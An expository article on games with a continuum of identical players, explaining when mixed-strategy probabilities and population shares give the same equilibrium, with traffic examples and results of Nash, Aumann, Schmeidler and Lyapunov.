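# Pure and Mixed Equilibria in Games with a Continuum of Identical Players

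## Mixed strategies and the idea of a continuum of players

A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, for example action X with probability 0.3 and action Y with probability 0.7. The same numbers can also describe a large population in which nobody randomises, with 30 per cent always choosing X and 70 per cent always choosing Y. Game theorists often switch between these descriptions without comment. Whether this is justified has an exact mathematical answer when the players are identical and so numerous that no single player can affect the result.

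### Games and equilibria

A game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. The players choose once, at the same time. Because outcomes may depend on chance, the payoffs have to do more than rank them. Game theorists follow von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) and choose the numbers so that a player prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected payoff (the average payoff, weighted by the probabilities) is higher. Osborne (2004), in the textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, describes experiments in which a significant fraction of subjects make choices that violate this assumption, but keeps it, as most of the field does.

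The central definitions come from Nash (1950), *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. A pure strategy is a single action taken for certain, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A list of strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium if no player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. His proof maps each list of strategies to the set of lists that are best replies to it. This set is convex (it contains every average of its members) and the mapping has a closed graph, so by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem some list is a best reply to itself.

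The running example is a small game from Osborne's chapter. Two players each choose X or Y, and both do well only if they choose differently, like two radio operators who must avoid sharing a channel. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2: X | Player 2: Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: X | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1: Y | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria in pure strategies, one with player 1 on X and player 2 on Y, the other the reverse. Both require the players to choose different actions, even though the game is symmetric. The players have the same action set, and a player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and the opponent's, not on who is player 1. In a symmetric equilibrium all players use the same strategy. This game has none in pure strategies, since two players who both choose X earn nothing and either would gain by moving to Y.

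The game does have a symmetric mixed equilibrium. Suppose the opponent chooses X with probability q. Then X has an expected payoff of 1 − q, the probability that the opponent chooses Y, and Y has an expected payoff of q. X is strictly better if q is below ½, and Y is strictly better if q is above ½. The two actions are equally good only at q = ½, so a mixture is a best reply only there. In the one symmetric equilibrium, both players therefore choose X with probability ½, and each has an expected payoff of ½. Every symmetric game with finitely many actions has at least one symmetric mixed equilibrium, and Osborne argues that this kind of equilibrium is more compelling when the players come from a single homogeneous population and cannot coordinate on different roles.

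### The indifference puzzle

In general, a player's expected payoff from a mixed strategy is the average of the expected payoffs from its actions, weighted by their probabilities. If one of those actions gave a lower expected payoff than another, the player could do better by moving probability to the better one. So in equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability gives that player the same expected payoff, and no unused action gives a higher one. Conversely, any list of strategies that meets these two conditions for every player is an equilibrium.

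It follows that a genuine mixture is never the only best reply. In the X/Y game, a player whose opponent mixes half and half earns ½ from X, from Y, and from any mixture of the two, so the player's own payoffs don't favour one half over any other probability. In equilibrium, player 1 must mix half and half to keep player 2 indifferent. If player 1 leaned towards X, player 2 would choose Y for certain.

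The symmetry of the example hides an odd feature of the mixed equilibrium, which is that each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs and not on their own. Suppose two people want to go to a concert together but like different composers. Player 1 gets 2 if they both go to concert B and 1 if they both go to concert S, player 2 gets 1 and 2, and both get 0 if they end up apart. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 chooses B with probability ⅔, because that makes player 2 indifferent, and player 2 chooses B with probability ⅓. If player 1's payoff from going to B together doubles from 2 to 4, player 1 still chooses B with probability ⅔, but player 2's probability of choosing B falls from ⅓ to ⅕.

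Osborne grants that players in a mixed equilibrium have no positive incentive to choose the equilibrium probabilities, and warns against the idea that they choose them to keep the opponent indifferent. The equilibrium conditions only describe a pattern of behaviour that nobody has a reason to leave. John Harsanyi was more concerned. At the December 1994 Nobel seminar in Stockholm, published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), he observed that each player in a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other best replies, which makes such equilibria potentially unstable. His remedy was to derive the mixing from small random variations in the players' payoffs.

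The fact that people sometimes randomise on purpose does not help much either. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in lecture notes also titled *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, give the examples of bluffing in poker and random tax audits, and note that the motive there is usually to influence somebody else. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know how often it audits, and it is not indifferent between audit rates. That motive is absent from a mixed equilibrium, where each player takes the others' behaviour as fixed.

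### Nash's mass-action reading

Nash had already offered a way around the difficulty in his 1950 Princeton doctoral thesis, where he describes a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium points on page 21. Harold Kuhn, who chaired the Nobel seminar, said there that the interpretation appears in none of Nash's other publications, so readers of *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), the article based on the thesis, did not see it. Selten, in remarks prepared with the biologist Peter Hammerstein, described it as buried in the dissertation and missing from the textbooks, while biologists, who came to game theory in the 1970s, found the same idea natural from the beginning.

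Jörgen Weibull quoted the following argument at the seminar. Suppose that each position in the game has a population of participants, that each play brings together one participant drawn at random from each population, and that each pure strategy has a stable average frequency within its population. Participants in different positions do not collaborate, so the probability of any combination of pure strategies is the product of their frequencies. The probability would be the same if one player in each position mixed independently, with the frequencies as probabilities. The participants need not understand the game or reason about it. If they learn from experience how well each pure strategy does, they will use only the strategies that do best. Every strategy with a positive frequency is then a best reply, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

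In this account, each player always makes the same choice, and the randomness comes from who meets whom. In the X/Y game, where one population can fill both positions, half of the members always choose X and half always choose Y, so each member meets an X-player half the time. Osborne treats this state as equivalent to one in which every member randomises, because an opponent chooses X with the same probability either way. In another of his examples, a fixed share of repair experts is always honest and the rest always cheat, while a fixed share of customers is always trusting; honest and dishonest experts earn the same. Nobody has to randomise with an exact probability, but the constant shares still need an explanation. Nash's argument starts from frequencies that are already stable. Weibull pointed out at the same seminar that if people only imitate strategies already in use, a population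 can settle outside equilibrium, because people cannot copy a better strategy that nobody uses.

A second difficulty arises when populations are finite. Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011), in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability*, note that some equilibria of the underlying game then have no mass-action counterpart. One reason is that a share of a finite population is a ratio of whole numbers, and equilibrium probabilities need not be. Suppose three people witness a crime, each wants someone to call the police, and calling costs the caller half of what each person gains if someone calls. In the symmetric equilibrium each calls with probability 1 − 1/√2, about 0.293, and no finite population can have exactly that share of callers.

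In a finite population, players are not quite indifferent even when the shares playing each strategy match the mixed equilibrium. Suppose 100 people meet in random pairs to play the X/Y game, with 50 on X and 50 on Y. Someone on X has 99 possible partners, of whom 50 are on Y, and so earns 50/99 on average. If that person switched to Y, they would match only with the 49 others on X and would earn 49/99. The difference of 1/99 arises because each person is a measurable part of the population. It shrinks as the population grows, but reaches zero only when a single person has no weight.

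### Players as points on a line

The standard way to give a single person no weight comes from economics. The theory of perfect competition assumes that each trader has negligible influence on the market, but its models had finitely many traders, each of whom must have some influence. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, resolved this mismatch by taking the set of traders to be [0,1], all the real numbers from 0 to 1. Totals then become integrals instead of sums, and changing a function at a single point doesn't change its integral, so one trader's action doesn't affect any total.

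Aumann expected readers to find the idea of a continuum of traders outlandish and compared it with fluid mechanics, where physicists treat a liquid as continuous though they know it consists of finitely many molecules. The continuum approximates a large finite number and makes the tools of mathematical analysis available. He argued that it is also more than a convenience, since his main theorem is false for any finite number of traders. The theorem states that the allocations of goods that a system of market prices can bring about are exactly those on which no group of traders of positive size can improve by dealing among themselves. Aumann also said that where some participants are large enough to matter individually, such as General Motors, the continuum is the wrong model, or at best part of one.

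Measure theory, the mathematics of size, provides the vocabulary for describing a continuum of players. The size of an interval of players from a to b is its length, b − a, so the whole population has size 1 and the players from 0.2 to 0.5 make up 30 per cent of it. A single player is an interval of length zero and has size zero. Players of size zero can still make up a population of size 1, because the rule that sizes add applies only to separate sets that can be numbered first, second, third and so on, and [0,1] has too many points to number this way. Any set of players that can be numbered, such as all those whose names are fractions, has size zero even if it is infinite. "Almost every player" means all players except a set of size zero.

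Only measurable sets have a well-defined size. They include every set that one can build from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. If there are finitely many actions, an assignment of actions to players is a measurable function when, for each action, the players who take it form a measurable set. Without this condition, "the share of the population that chooses X" has no meaning. Aumann regarded the requirement as purely technical because he considered non-measurable sets pathological and unlikely to arise in an economic model. That view is reasonable for traders with bundles of goods, but much less so when each member of a continuum makes an independent random choice.

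Aumann also remarked that a region of the plane, or any other measure space without atoms, would do as well as [0,1]. An atom is a set of positive size that has no part of smaller positive size, such as a single player who carries positive weight. In a finite population where each of N players counts for 1/N, every player is an atom. An atomless player space has total size 1 but no atoms, so every player is negligible. Aumann's remark is correct for his markets but needs qualification for games. Khan, Rath and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic uncertainty and the ex post Nash property in large games* that [0,1] with ordinary length has too few measurable sets to model a continuum of players who act independently at random.

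Their definitions of a game on such a space are now the usual ones, and they become simple when the players are identical. A pure profile is a measurable function f that assigns an action f(i) to each player i. It produces an action distribution τ, where τ(a) is the size of the set of players who take action a. In an anonymous game a player's payoff u(a, τ) depends only on the player's own action a and on τ. The profile f is an equilibrium if, for almost every player i,

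u(f(i), τ) ≥ u(a, τ) for every action a.

The same τ appears on both sides because a negligible player who changes action does not change the distribution. In a finite game, such a change does alter the distribution, as in the X/Y game with 100 people. If a continuum of people play that game in random pairs, X earns τ(Y) and Y earns τ(X). If the players with index below ½ choose X and the others choose Y, both actions earn ½, so nobody has a reason to switch.

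The same half-and-half split also describes a continuum in which every player tosses a fair coin. More generally, let p be a list of probabilities, one for each action, in an anonymous game with a continuum of identical players. We can read p as a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every player randomises with probabilities p, or as the action distribution τ when each player takes one action for certain. The question is whether these readings describe the same equilibrium, with the same shares and payoffs, and what must be true of the players and the game for them to do so. One difficulty is defining what it means for a continuum of people to toss coins independently, and showing that exactly half of the coins come up heads. Another is that every real population is finite. If the two readings do agree, we must also ask how much of the indifference puzzle this resolves.

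## Why shares and probabilities coincide when players are identical

Suppose a town has two roads into its centre, A and B, and every driver must take one. Let x be the share of drivers on road A. Road A takes 10 + 20x minutes and road B takes 18 + 10(1 − x) minutes, so each road slows down as more people use it. The drivers form a continuum of total size 1, they care only about travel time, and no single driver affects x.

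If half the drivers take A, the journey takes 20 minutes on A and 23 on B, so the drivers on B would do better to switch. If the share x of drivers on A is 0.7, the times are 24 and 21, and the drivers on A would do better to switch. The roads are equally fast when 10 + 20x = 28 − 10x, which gives x = 0.6 and 22 minutes on each. No other share is an equilibrium. If everybody uses A, it takes 30 minutes against 18 on B, and if nobody does, it takes 10 against 28, so drivers would want to switch in both cases.

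In the pure reading of this equilibrium, the drivers are the points of [0,1], and those in [0, 0.6) always take A while the others always take B. Both roads take 22 minutes, and no driver gains by switching, because one driver's switch leaves x at 0.6. In the mixed reading, each driver independently takes A with probability 0.6 every morning. If 60 per cent of the drivers then take A, the flow on each road is the same as in the pure reading, so both roads again take 22 minutes and no driver gains by choosing a different probability, including 0 or 1.

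Before game theorists studied games with a continuum of players, Wardrop (1952) proposed in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* that journey times are equal on all the routes in use, and shorter than the time a single vehicle would need on any unused route. Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2019) note in *Robust perfect equilibrium in large games* that this is Nash equilibrium for a continuum of players, and that the idea behind it goes back to Pigou (1920) and Knight (1924). Wardrop's rule restricts only the traffic on each route, not how individual drivers choose, so it fits both the pure reading, in which each driver has a fixed route, and the mixed reading, in which each driver picks one at random.

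### Three equivalent statements

In the general case, there are finitely many actions and all players have the same payoff function u(a, τ). In the road game, u is minus the travel time. We consider three statements about a list of shares τ*.

- **Mixed reading:** it is an equilibrium for every player to randomise with probabilities τ*.
- **Pure reading:** every pure profile with action distribution τ* is an equilibrium.
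- **Best-reply condition:** if τ*(a) > 0, then u(a, τ*) ≥ u(b, τ*) for every action b.

These are either all true or all false. The proof compares each of the two readings with the best-reply condition.

Suppose first that the best-reply condition holds, and take any pure profile with shares τ*. The players who take an action with zero share form a set of size zero. Almost every player therefore takes an action with a positive share, which by assumption is a best reply to τ*. One player's switch does not change τ*, so none of these players can gain by switching. The profile is therefore an equilibrium, which proves the pure reading.

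Conversely, suppose that the pure reading holds. A pure profile with shares τ* exists, because we can cut [0,1] into consecutive intervals, one for each action, with lengths equal to the shares. (The same kind of division works in any atomless player space, which has parts of every size between 0 and 1.) By assumption, this profile is an equilibrium. If τ*(a) > 0, the players who take a form a set of positive size. The equilibrium condition holds for almost every player, so it holds for some of them, which gives the best-reply condition u(a, τ*) ≥ u(b, τ*) for every b. The argument uses only one profile, so a single pure equilibrium with shares τ* makes every pure profile with those shares an equilibrium.

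For the mixed reading, let every player randomise with probabilities τ* and assume that the realised shares are also τ*. A player who uses some lottery q over the actions then has the expected payoff

Σ q(a) u(a, τ*), summed over all actions a.

Let v be the highest payoff that any action earns against τ*. A lottery q has average payoff v exactly when it puts all its weight on actions that earn v. So τ* is a best reply if and only if every action with τ*(a) > 0 earns v, which is again the best-reply condition. Almost every player gets v in each of these equilibria, so they have the same payoffs as well as the same shares.

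The best-reply condition on its own is the usual definition of equilibrium in the study of large populations. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, adopts it for games among many small, anonymous agents with the same actions and payoffs. Such a game has at least one equilibrium whenever payoffs vary continuously with the shares, by the same fixed-point theorem of Kakutani that Nash used. Sandholm also rewrites the condition as a single inequality:

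Σ τ*(a) u(a, τ*) ≥ Σ q(a) u(a, τ*) for every list of probabilities q.

The left-hand side is both the average payoff in a population with shares τ* and the expected payoff of one player in that population who randomises with probabilities τ*. The agents in Sandholm's model choose only pure strategies, but a randomising player would have to satisfy the same inequality.

If members of the population meet in random pairs to play a symmetric two-player game, u(a, τ) is the expected payoff of action a against one opponent who mixes with probabilities τ. The best-reply condition is then the same as the condition for a symmetric equilibrium of the two-player game. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* also notes this correspondence. For example, the half-and-half population in the X/Y game corresponds to the equilibrium in which both players mix half and half. The game's two pure equilibria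 have no counterpart in a single population, because its members cannot tell which of the two positions they occupy.

### Where each assumption enters

Because each player is negligible, they all compare the actions against the same τ*. A haulage firm that controlled a tenth of the traffic, all of it on B, could not do this, because moving to A would raise x from 0.6 to 0.7 and A would then take 24 minutes. The firm would strictly prefer to stay on B, although a single commuter is indifferent. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in any finite population, such as ten drivers.

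Under anonymity, the shares are all a player needs to know about what the others do. Suppose instead that the drivers in [0, 0.4) tow trailers, which slow down the traffic behind them. If the drivers in [0, 0.6) take A, all the trailers are on A. If the drivers in [0.4, 1] take A, all the trailers are on B. Both profiles have the same shares but different travel times, so one may be an equilibrium and the other not.

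When all players have the same payoffs, a best reply for one is a best reply for all, so the players are interchangeable. If their payoffs differ, the shares on each road could be right even though some drivers are on the wrong road, as happens below when some drivers face a detour.

Expected utility matters only for the mixed reading, where it makes the value of a lottery the average of the payoffs from its actions. It matters little in the road game, because both roads take exactly 22 minutes in equilibrium and a driver who randomises between them runs no risk. It matters more when two equally good actions carry different risks, such as a safe action and a gamble. A player who violates expected utility might strictly prefer either action to a mixture of the two. Everyone randomising would then not be an equilibrium, but the pure profiles with the same shares would still be equilibria.

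The argument above also assumed that the realised shares equal the probabilities. This must be true on every morning, except for a set of mornings with probability zero. An average share of 60 per cent on road A over many mornings isn't enough. For example, if the time on road A is changed to 4 + 50x² minutes, both roads still take 22 minutes at x = 0.6. But if the share is 0.5 on half of the mornings and 0.7 on the other half, it averages 0.6, while road A takes 22.5 minutes on average and road B takes 22. Drivers who choose before they know the day's traffic would then all prefer B. With straight-line travel times, as in the original example, the fluctuations cancel and the average share is enough.

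One can avoid the difficulty by defining the shares as the average of the players' probabilities. Khan and colleagues distinguish randomised profiles from mixed profiles. A randomised profile assigns each player a list of probabilities and leaves the draws out of the model, so its action distribution is simply that average. If everybody has the probabilities τ*, the shares are τ* by definition, and the proof above is complete. This does not establish that a continuum of people who made independent draws would divide in those proportions. A mixed profile does include the draws: each player's action is a random variable, and the draws are independent across players. For mixed profiles the equivalence therefore depends on an exact law of large numbers. The ordinary law is not enough, because it concerns the limit of growing finite samples.

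### One symmetric equilibrium and many asymmetric ones

If every driver in the road game uses the same probability of taking A, that probability must be 0.6, so there is exactly one symmetric mixed equilibrium. There are infinitely many pure equilibria, since any set of drivers of size 0.6 can be the set that takes A. There are also equilibria in which some drivers randomise and others don't, or in which different drivers use different probabilities. The table gives each driver's probability of taking A in four equilibria.

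| | Drivers in [0, 0.2) | Drivers in [0.2, 0.6) | Drivers in [0.6, 1] | Share on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Pure, other drivers on A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Symmetric mixed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Partly mixed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The general rule covers all four rows. Let g(i) be the list of probabilities that player i uses, and let τ* be the population average of these lists. If τ* satisfies the best-reply condition, then g is an equilibrium. If a group of positive size put weight on an inferior action, that action would have a positive share in τ*, which the condition rules out. So almost every player randomises only among best replies, whatever the individual probabilities are. Pure profiles are the case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

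In game theory, purification means replacing a randomised equilibrium with a pure one that has the same shares and payoffs. With identical players and finitely many actions, this only requires dividing the line of players into intervals, one for each action, with lengths equal to the shares. The reverse step is just as easy, because every player can be given the average of all players' probabilities.

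In the pure equilibria, identical players behave differently, and nothing in their payoffs explains why the driver at 0.59 takes A and the driver at 0.61 takes B. Cabral (1988), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in Symmetric Games with Many Players*, met this problem in models of firms that enter an industry and of shops that charge different prices for the same good. The pure equilibria of such models differ only in which players take each action, so we need to explain how the players settle on one of them. A few players might do so by talking to each other, but a large number would find it hard. Cabral therefore proposed treating the asymmetric outcome as the approximate result of a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which nobody needs to know who has which role. He proved a version of this for games with finitely many players and two actions.

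Chen, Qiao and colleagues make the same point with a road network of three routes. The first always takes half an hour. The second takes half an hour if at most half of the drivers use it, and longer otherwise. The third is a narrow short cut that takes ⅓ + r hours, where r is the share of drivers on it. In equilibrium one driver in six uses the short cut, which then takes half an hour like the others. The drivers can reach a pure equilibrium only if somebody tells them which sixth should take the short cut. In the mixed equilibrium each driver rolls a die, takes the short cut on a one, and otherwise takes the first route.

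The three-route network also has equilibria in which up to half of the drivers use the second route. That route is never faster than the highway and sometimes slower, so a driver who thought the traffic forecast might be slightly wrong would avoid it. Chen and colleagues use this to argue for a stricter definition of equilibrium. The equivalence of shares and probabilities does not rule out these equilibria, because it holds for each list of equilibrium shares separately.

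In any of these equilibria, a driver only needs to know the shares. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (2020), in *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*, point out that a list of shares can represent either the actual distribution of actions or one player's belief about it. In equilibrium the belief must be right, which is very demanding for players who meet only once. Cerreia-Vioglio et al. consider it less so for commuters, since every commuter needs the same guess and traffic is much the same from day to day. A driver with the right belief about the shares cannot tell from travel times whether the others have fixed habits or draw from urns.

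### Several types of player

Suppose half of the drivers live further out and need an extra 3 minutes to reach road B. If the share x of drivers on road A is 0.6, the outer drivers compare 22 minutes on A with 25 on B, so all of them take A. The inner drivers still face 22 minutes on both roads. The outer drivers make up 0.5 of the 0.6, so the remaining 0.1 must come from the inner drivers, one in five of whom takes A.

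The overall share on A is the same as before, but it no longer works as a common probability. If everybody took A with probability 0.6, the outer drivers would want to always take A. Some pure profiles with 60 per cent on A are not equilibria either, because they send outer drivers to B. The equivalence still holds within each type. Any fifth of the inner drivers can take A, or each inner driver can take A with probability 0.2.

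In general, let there be finitely many types, where type k makes up a positive share m_k of the population and has its own payoff function u_k(a, τ). Let σ_k(a) be the share of type k that takes action a. The overall shares are then

τ(a) = Σ m_k σ_k(a), summed over all types k.

The following statements are again equivalent: (i) it is an equilibrium for every player of each type k to randomise with probabilities σ_k; (ii) every pure profile with shares σ_k within each type k is an equilibrium; and (iii) for each type k, every action a with σ_k(a) > 0 is a best reply to τ. The earlier proof applies to each type in turn, because each type is a continuum of identical players and no single player's switch changes τ.

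As with identical players, replacing the probabilities that members of a type use with their average gives the whole type one lottery and leaves the shares unchanged. Sun, Sun and Yu (2020), in *The individualistic foundation of equilibrium distribution*, call an equilibrium with one lottery for each type a type-symmetric randomised equilibrium. They show that if the player space is [0,1] with ordinary length, each equilibrium distribution of a large game is determined by one such equilibrium.

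The term "mixed strategy" sometimes refers to shares rather than lotteries, as in Milchtaich's (2000) *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*. In a crowding game, a player's payoff depends on the player's own action and on how many others choose it, and falls as that number rises. The road game with two types of driver is an example. Milchtaich uses "representative players", each of whom stands for one or more identical players of size zero. A representative player's mixed strategy is the distribution of actions among the people represented, and Milchtaich states explicitly that it is not a lottery. The usage comes from replicating a finite game, which replaces each player with m copies that each have 1/m of the original weight and can choose different actions. In this framework, an atom in the population measure is a type with positive total weight, not a large player.

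Milchtaich defines equilibrium by the best-reply condition for each type, so the theorems hold for both shares and lotteries, given the exact law of large numbers. One theorem states that all equilibria of a large crowding game have the same overall shares and the same payoffs. For identical players, suppose that two different lists of shares, τ and τ′, were equilibria with payoffs v and v′. Some action a has a larger share in τ than in τ′. Players use a under τ, so it earns v there. Under τ′ it is less crowded and earns more than v, so v′ must be larger than v. But some other action has a larger share in τ′ than in τ, and the same argument shows that v is larger than v′, which is a contradiction. The theorem does not apply to the three-route network because the travel time on two of its routes stays constant as traffic grows.

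The overall shares are thus unique, but the shares within each type need not be. Without the detour, the inner and outer drivers are identical, and the 60 per cent on A could consist of 80 per cent of the outer drivers and 40 per cent of the inner ones, or of many other combinations. A detour of even one second makes the shares within each type unique, since all the outer drivers then strictly prefer A. Milchtaich proves that almost all large crowding games, in a precise topological sense, have a unique equilibrium. With finitely many types, this means that the shares within every type are unique. When a type divides among several actions, the equilibrium still does not determine which individuals take which action.

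The same analysis limits how many types can divide between actions. With finitely many types, the number of best replies beyond the first, summed over all types, is at most the number of actions minus one in equilibrium, except in games with ties of the kind just described. With two roads, at most one type of driver can be indifferent, however many types there are. Milchtaich applies this to animal species competing for food, with species as types and habitats as actions. The number of species that do equally well in more than one habitat is then generally smaller than the number of habitats, so if many species share a few habitats, most of them must be specialists. For the few species that spread out, the equilibrium condition fixes the proportions in each habitat, but not whether each animal keeps to one habitat or moves between them at random with the same frequencies.

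## Schmeidler's theorem on pure equilibria

The result for several types assumes that there are finitely many of them. But commuters differ in where they live, where they work and how much they mind a delay, and perhaps no two of them have the same payoffs. Every type then has size zero, and there is no group of identical players to divide in the right proportions. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, proved that a pure equilibrium exists even so, as long as the rest of the population affects each player only through the action distribution. ("Nonatomic" is another word for atomless.)

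The problem came from traffic planning. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, including Schmeidler, recall that he had a second job on a team advising on transport in Tel Aviv. This led to a theorem in the doctoral thesis he submitted in Jerusalem in 1969, and then to the article. Their standard example is commuters who choose a bridge or a tunnel into the city every day. Economists already had models of markets with infinitely many traders and of cooperative games with infinitely many players, but not of games in which infinitely many players each act alone.

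### Two existence theorems

The players are the points of [0,1], measured by length, and they share a finite set of actions. A randomised profile is a measurable function x that gives player i a list x(i) of action probabilities. The possible lists form the probability simplex, a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three. Its corners are the lists that put probability 1 on a single action, so a pure profile assigns almost every player a corner.

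Each player i has a payoff function u_i(a, x), which may depend on the whole profile x as well as the player's own action a, and may differ between players. The profile x is an equilibrium if almost every player puts positive probability only on actions that maximize their payoff against x.

The theorems need two technical conditions. One is that for any profile and any two actions, the players who prefer the first action to the second form a measurable set. The other is that payoffs vary continuously with the profile in the weak sense. A sequence of profiles converges weakly to x if, for every measurable group of players, the group's average probability of each action converges to its average under x. A weakly continuous payoff therefore responds to the average behaviour of groups, not to the fine pattern of who does what within them.

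- **Theorem 1:** under these conditions, the game has an equilibrium in randomised profiles.
- **Theorem 2:** if, in addition, each player's payoff depends on x only through its average over all players, the game has a pure equilibrium.

The average of x is the action distribution τ, so Theorem 2 covers anonymous games in which players may have different payoff functions u_i(a, τ).

The proof of Theorem 1 follows Nash's. Let R(x) be the set of all profiles in which almost every player uses only best replies to x. An equilibrium is a profile x that belongs to R(x). R(x) is not empty, because each player can choose the first best reply on a numbered list of actions, and the condition on preferences makes the resulting profile measurable. It is convex, because a mixture of two lotteries over best replies is another lottery over best replies.

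To prove the closed-graph property, suppose that the profiles x¹, x², … converge weakly to x, that each yᵏ is a best reply to xᵏ, and that the yᵏ converge weakly to y. We have to show that y is a best reply to x. If action a is inferior for player i against x, then by continuity it is inferior against xᵏ from some k onwards, and from then on player i gives it no weight in yᵏ. Let S_m be the set of players for whom this is true from k = m onwards. As a group, S_m puts no weight on a in any yᵏ with k ≥ m, and so none in the limit y. The players in S_m who put weight on a in y therefore form a set of size zero. Every player for whom a is inferior against x belongs to some S_m, and a countable union of sets of size zero has size zero, so almost all of these players put no weight on a in y.

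Kakutani's theorem applies to lists of finitely many numbers, whereas a profile has a continuum of entries. Schmeidler therefore cites Fan and Glicksberg's extensions, which require the set of profiles to be compact, meaning that every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a profile in the set. The proof uses weak convergence to meet this requirement. If the players are divided into 2k equal intervals that choose X and Y alternately, an individual player may keep switching actions as k grows, but the share of every group playing X approaches one half. The weak limit is the profile in which everybody plays X with probability ½. Since a sequence of pure profiles can have a randomised limit, the set of pure profiles is not compact, and the proof has to start from the larger set that includes randomised profiles.

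According to *Nash equilibrium and the law of large numbers* (1998), Páscoa showed that the equilibria in Theorem 1, which leave out the random draws, might not correspond to equilibria of players who actually randomise.

### From a randomised equilibrium to a pure one

The proof of Theorem 2 starts with a randomised equilibrium x* whose action distribution is τ*. B(i) is player i's set of best replies to τ*. We want a pure profile f in which almost every player i takes an action from B(i) and the action distribution is still τ*. Any such f is an equilibrium, because almost every player is playing a best reply to the distribution that f produces.

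Balder (2008), in *Comments on purification in continuum games*, calls these two requirements external and internal stability. A purification is externally stable if it leaves unchanged everything through which others affect a player, and internally stable if each player takes an action that had positive probability in the original profile. In a randomised equilibrium all such actions are best replies, so internal stability ensures that f(i) is in B(i) and that the player keeps the same payoff.

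Cutting [0,1] into intervals is enough when players are identical, because B(i) is the same for everyone. When players differ, it also matters who is in each interval. In the road game with a detour, for example, a single cut at 0.6 can assign most of the drivers who face the detour to the wrong road.

With finitely many actions, we solve this by grouping players by their set of best replies. With two roads there are at most three groups: players who strictly prefer A, those who strictly prefer B, and those who are indifferent. With three actions there are at most seven. We cut each group into parts, one for each action, whose sizes match the total probability the group puts on each action under x*. Even if a group G is scattered over [0,1], the size of its part to the left of a point c grows continuously from zero to the size of G as c moves from 0 to 1. It takes every value in between,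 so a few cut points divide the group as required. Everyone gets a best reply, and the shares add up to τ*.

If players differ only in their payoffs, cutting is enough, provided we cut each group separately. A single cut of the whole population fails. We need stronger mathematics when players also differ in their effect on others, or when their sets of alternatives vary without limit.

### Lyapunov's theorem

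Suppose that vehicle i weighs 1 + i tons, so the total weight is 1.5. Travel times depend on both the number of vehicles on each road and their combined weight, and every driver takes A with probability 0.6 in equilibrium. Road A then carries 0.6 of the vehicles and a weight of 0.9. The pure profile with [0, 0.6) on A has the same number of vehicles there but a weight of only 0.78, while [0.4, 1] gives 1.02. As an interval of length 0.6 slides from left to right, the weight rises continuously and reaches 0.9 at [0.2, 0.8), so the pure profile with that interval on A matches the equilibrium in both number and weight.

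If payoffs also depended on noise, fuel use and several other quantities, sliding a single interval would no longer be enough to match them all. Lyapunov's convexity theorem of 1940 guarantees that some set of players still matches them. Given any finite number of atomless measures on the player space, such as head-count, weight and noise, each measurable set C of players gives a point whose coordinates are its sizes under these measures. By the theorem, the set of all such points is convex and compact. In the example, the empty set gives the point (0, 0) and the whole population gives (1, 1.5). By convexity, every point on the line segment between them, including (0.6, 0.9), also comes from some set of players.

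The result is surprising because the definition of the points does not make it obvious that they form a convex set. For a finite population the points are isolated, and the average of two of them usually corresponds to no group. Artstein (1990) gave a three-page proof in *Yet another proof of the Lyapunov convexity theorem*.

Aumann turned this into a statement about choices. Suppose that each player i has a set F(i) of permitted values. Aumann's integral of F is the set of all averages the population can produce when each player i picks one value from F(i), in a measurable way. If F(i) is {0, 1} for everyone, the population can produce any average between 0 and 1, since any share of the players can pick 1. Allowing each player to choose any number between 0 and 1 adds no new averages. By Aumann's identity of 1965, the same holds for every such F on an atomless player space: replacing each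 F(i) by its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members, leaves the integral unchanged.

The identity immediately gives the pure step of Theorem 2, and according to Balder it is the tool Schmeidler used. Let F(i) be the corners of the simplex that correspond to player i's best replies. The convex hull of F(i) is the set of all lotteries over those replies. It contains x*(i) for almost every player, so τ* belongs to the integral of the convex hulls and, by the identity, to the integral of F. Some pure profile of best replies therefore has the shares τ*.

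### An earlier theorem from statistics

Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz had solved a closely related problem in 1951, with statistical decisions in mind. A statistician observes a value i and must choose one of finitely many decisions. The observation has one of several possible distributions, all atomless. A randomised rule chooses decision j with probability δ_j(i). Their theorem provides a rule without randomisation that leads to each decision with the same probability as before, whichever of the distributions is the true one. Formally, for atomless measures μ₁, …, μ_m there is a partition of the observations into sets C_j, one for each decision, such that

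∫ δ_j dμ_k = μ_k(C_j) for every decision j and every measure μ_k.

This contains the convexity part of Lyapunov's theorem as a special case.

It applies to a large game if we treat observations as players and decisions as actions. Each group of players with the same best replies has its own measure, which is the length of the part of a set that lies in that group. The set C_j consists of the players who take action j. If a group puts no probability on an action under x*, the formula implies that only a set of its members of size zero takes that action. The partition is therefore a pure equilibrium with the same share of players taking each action as x*.

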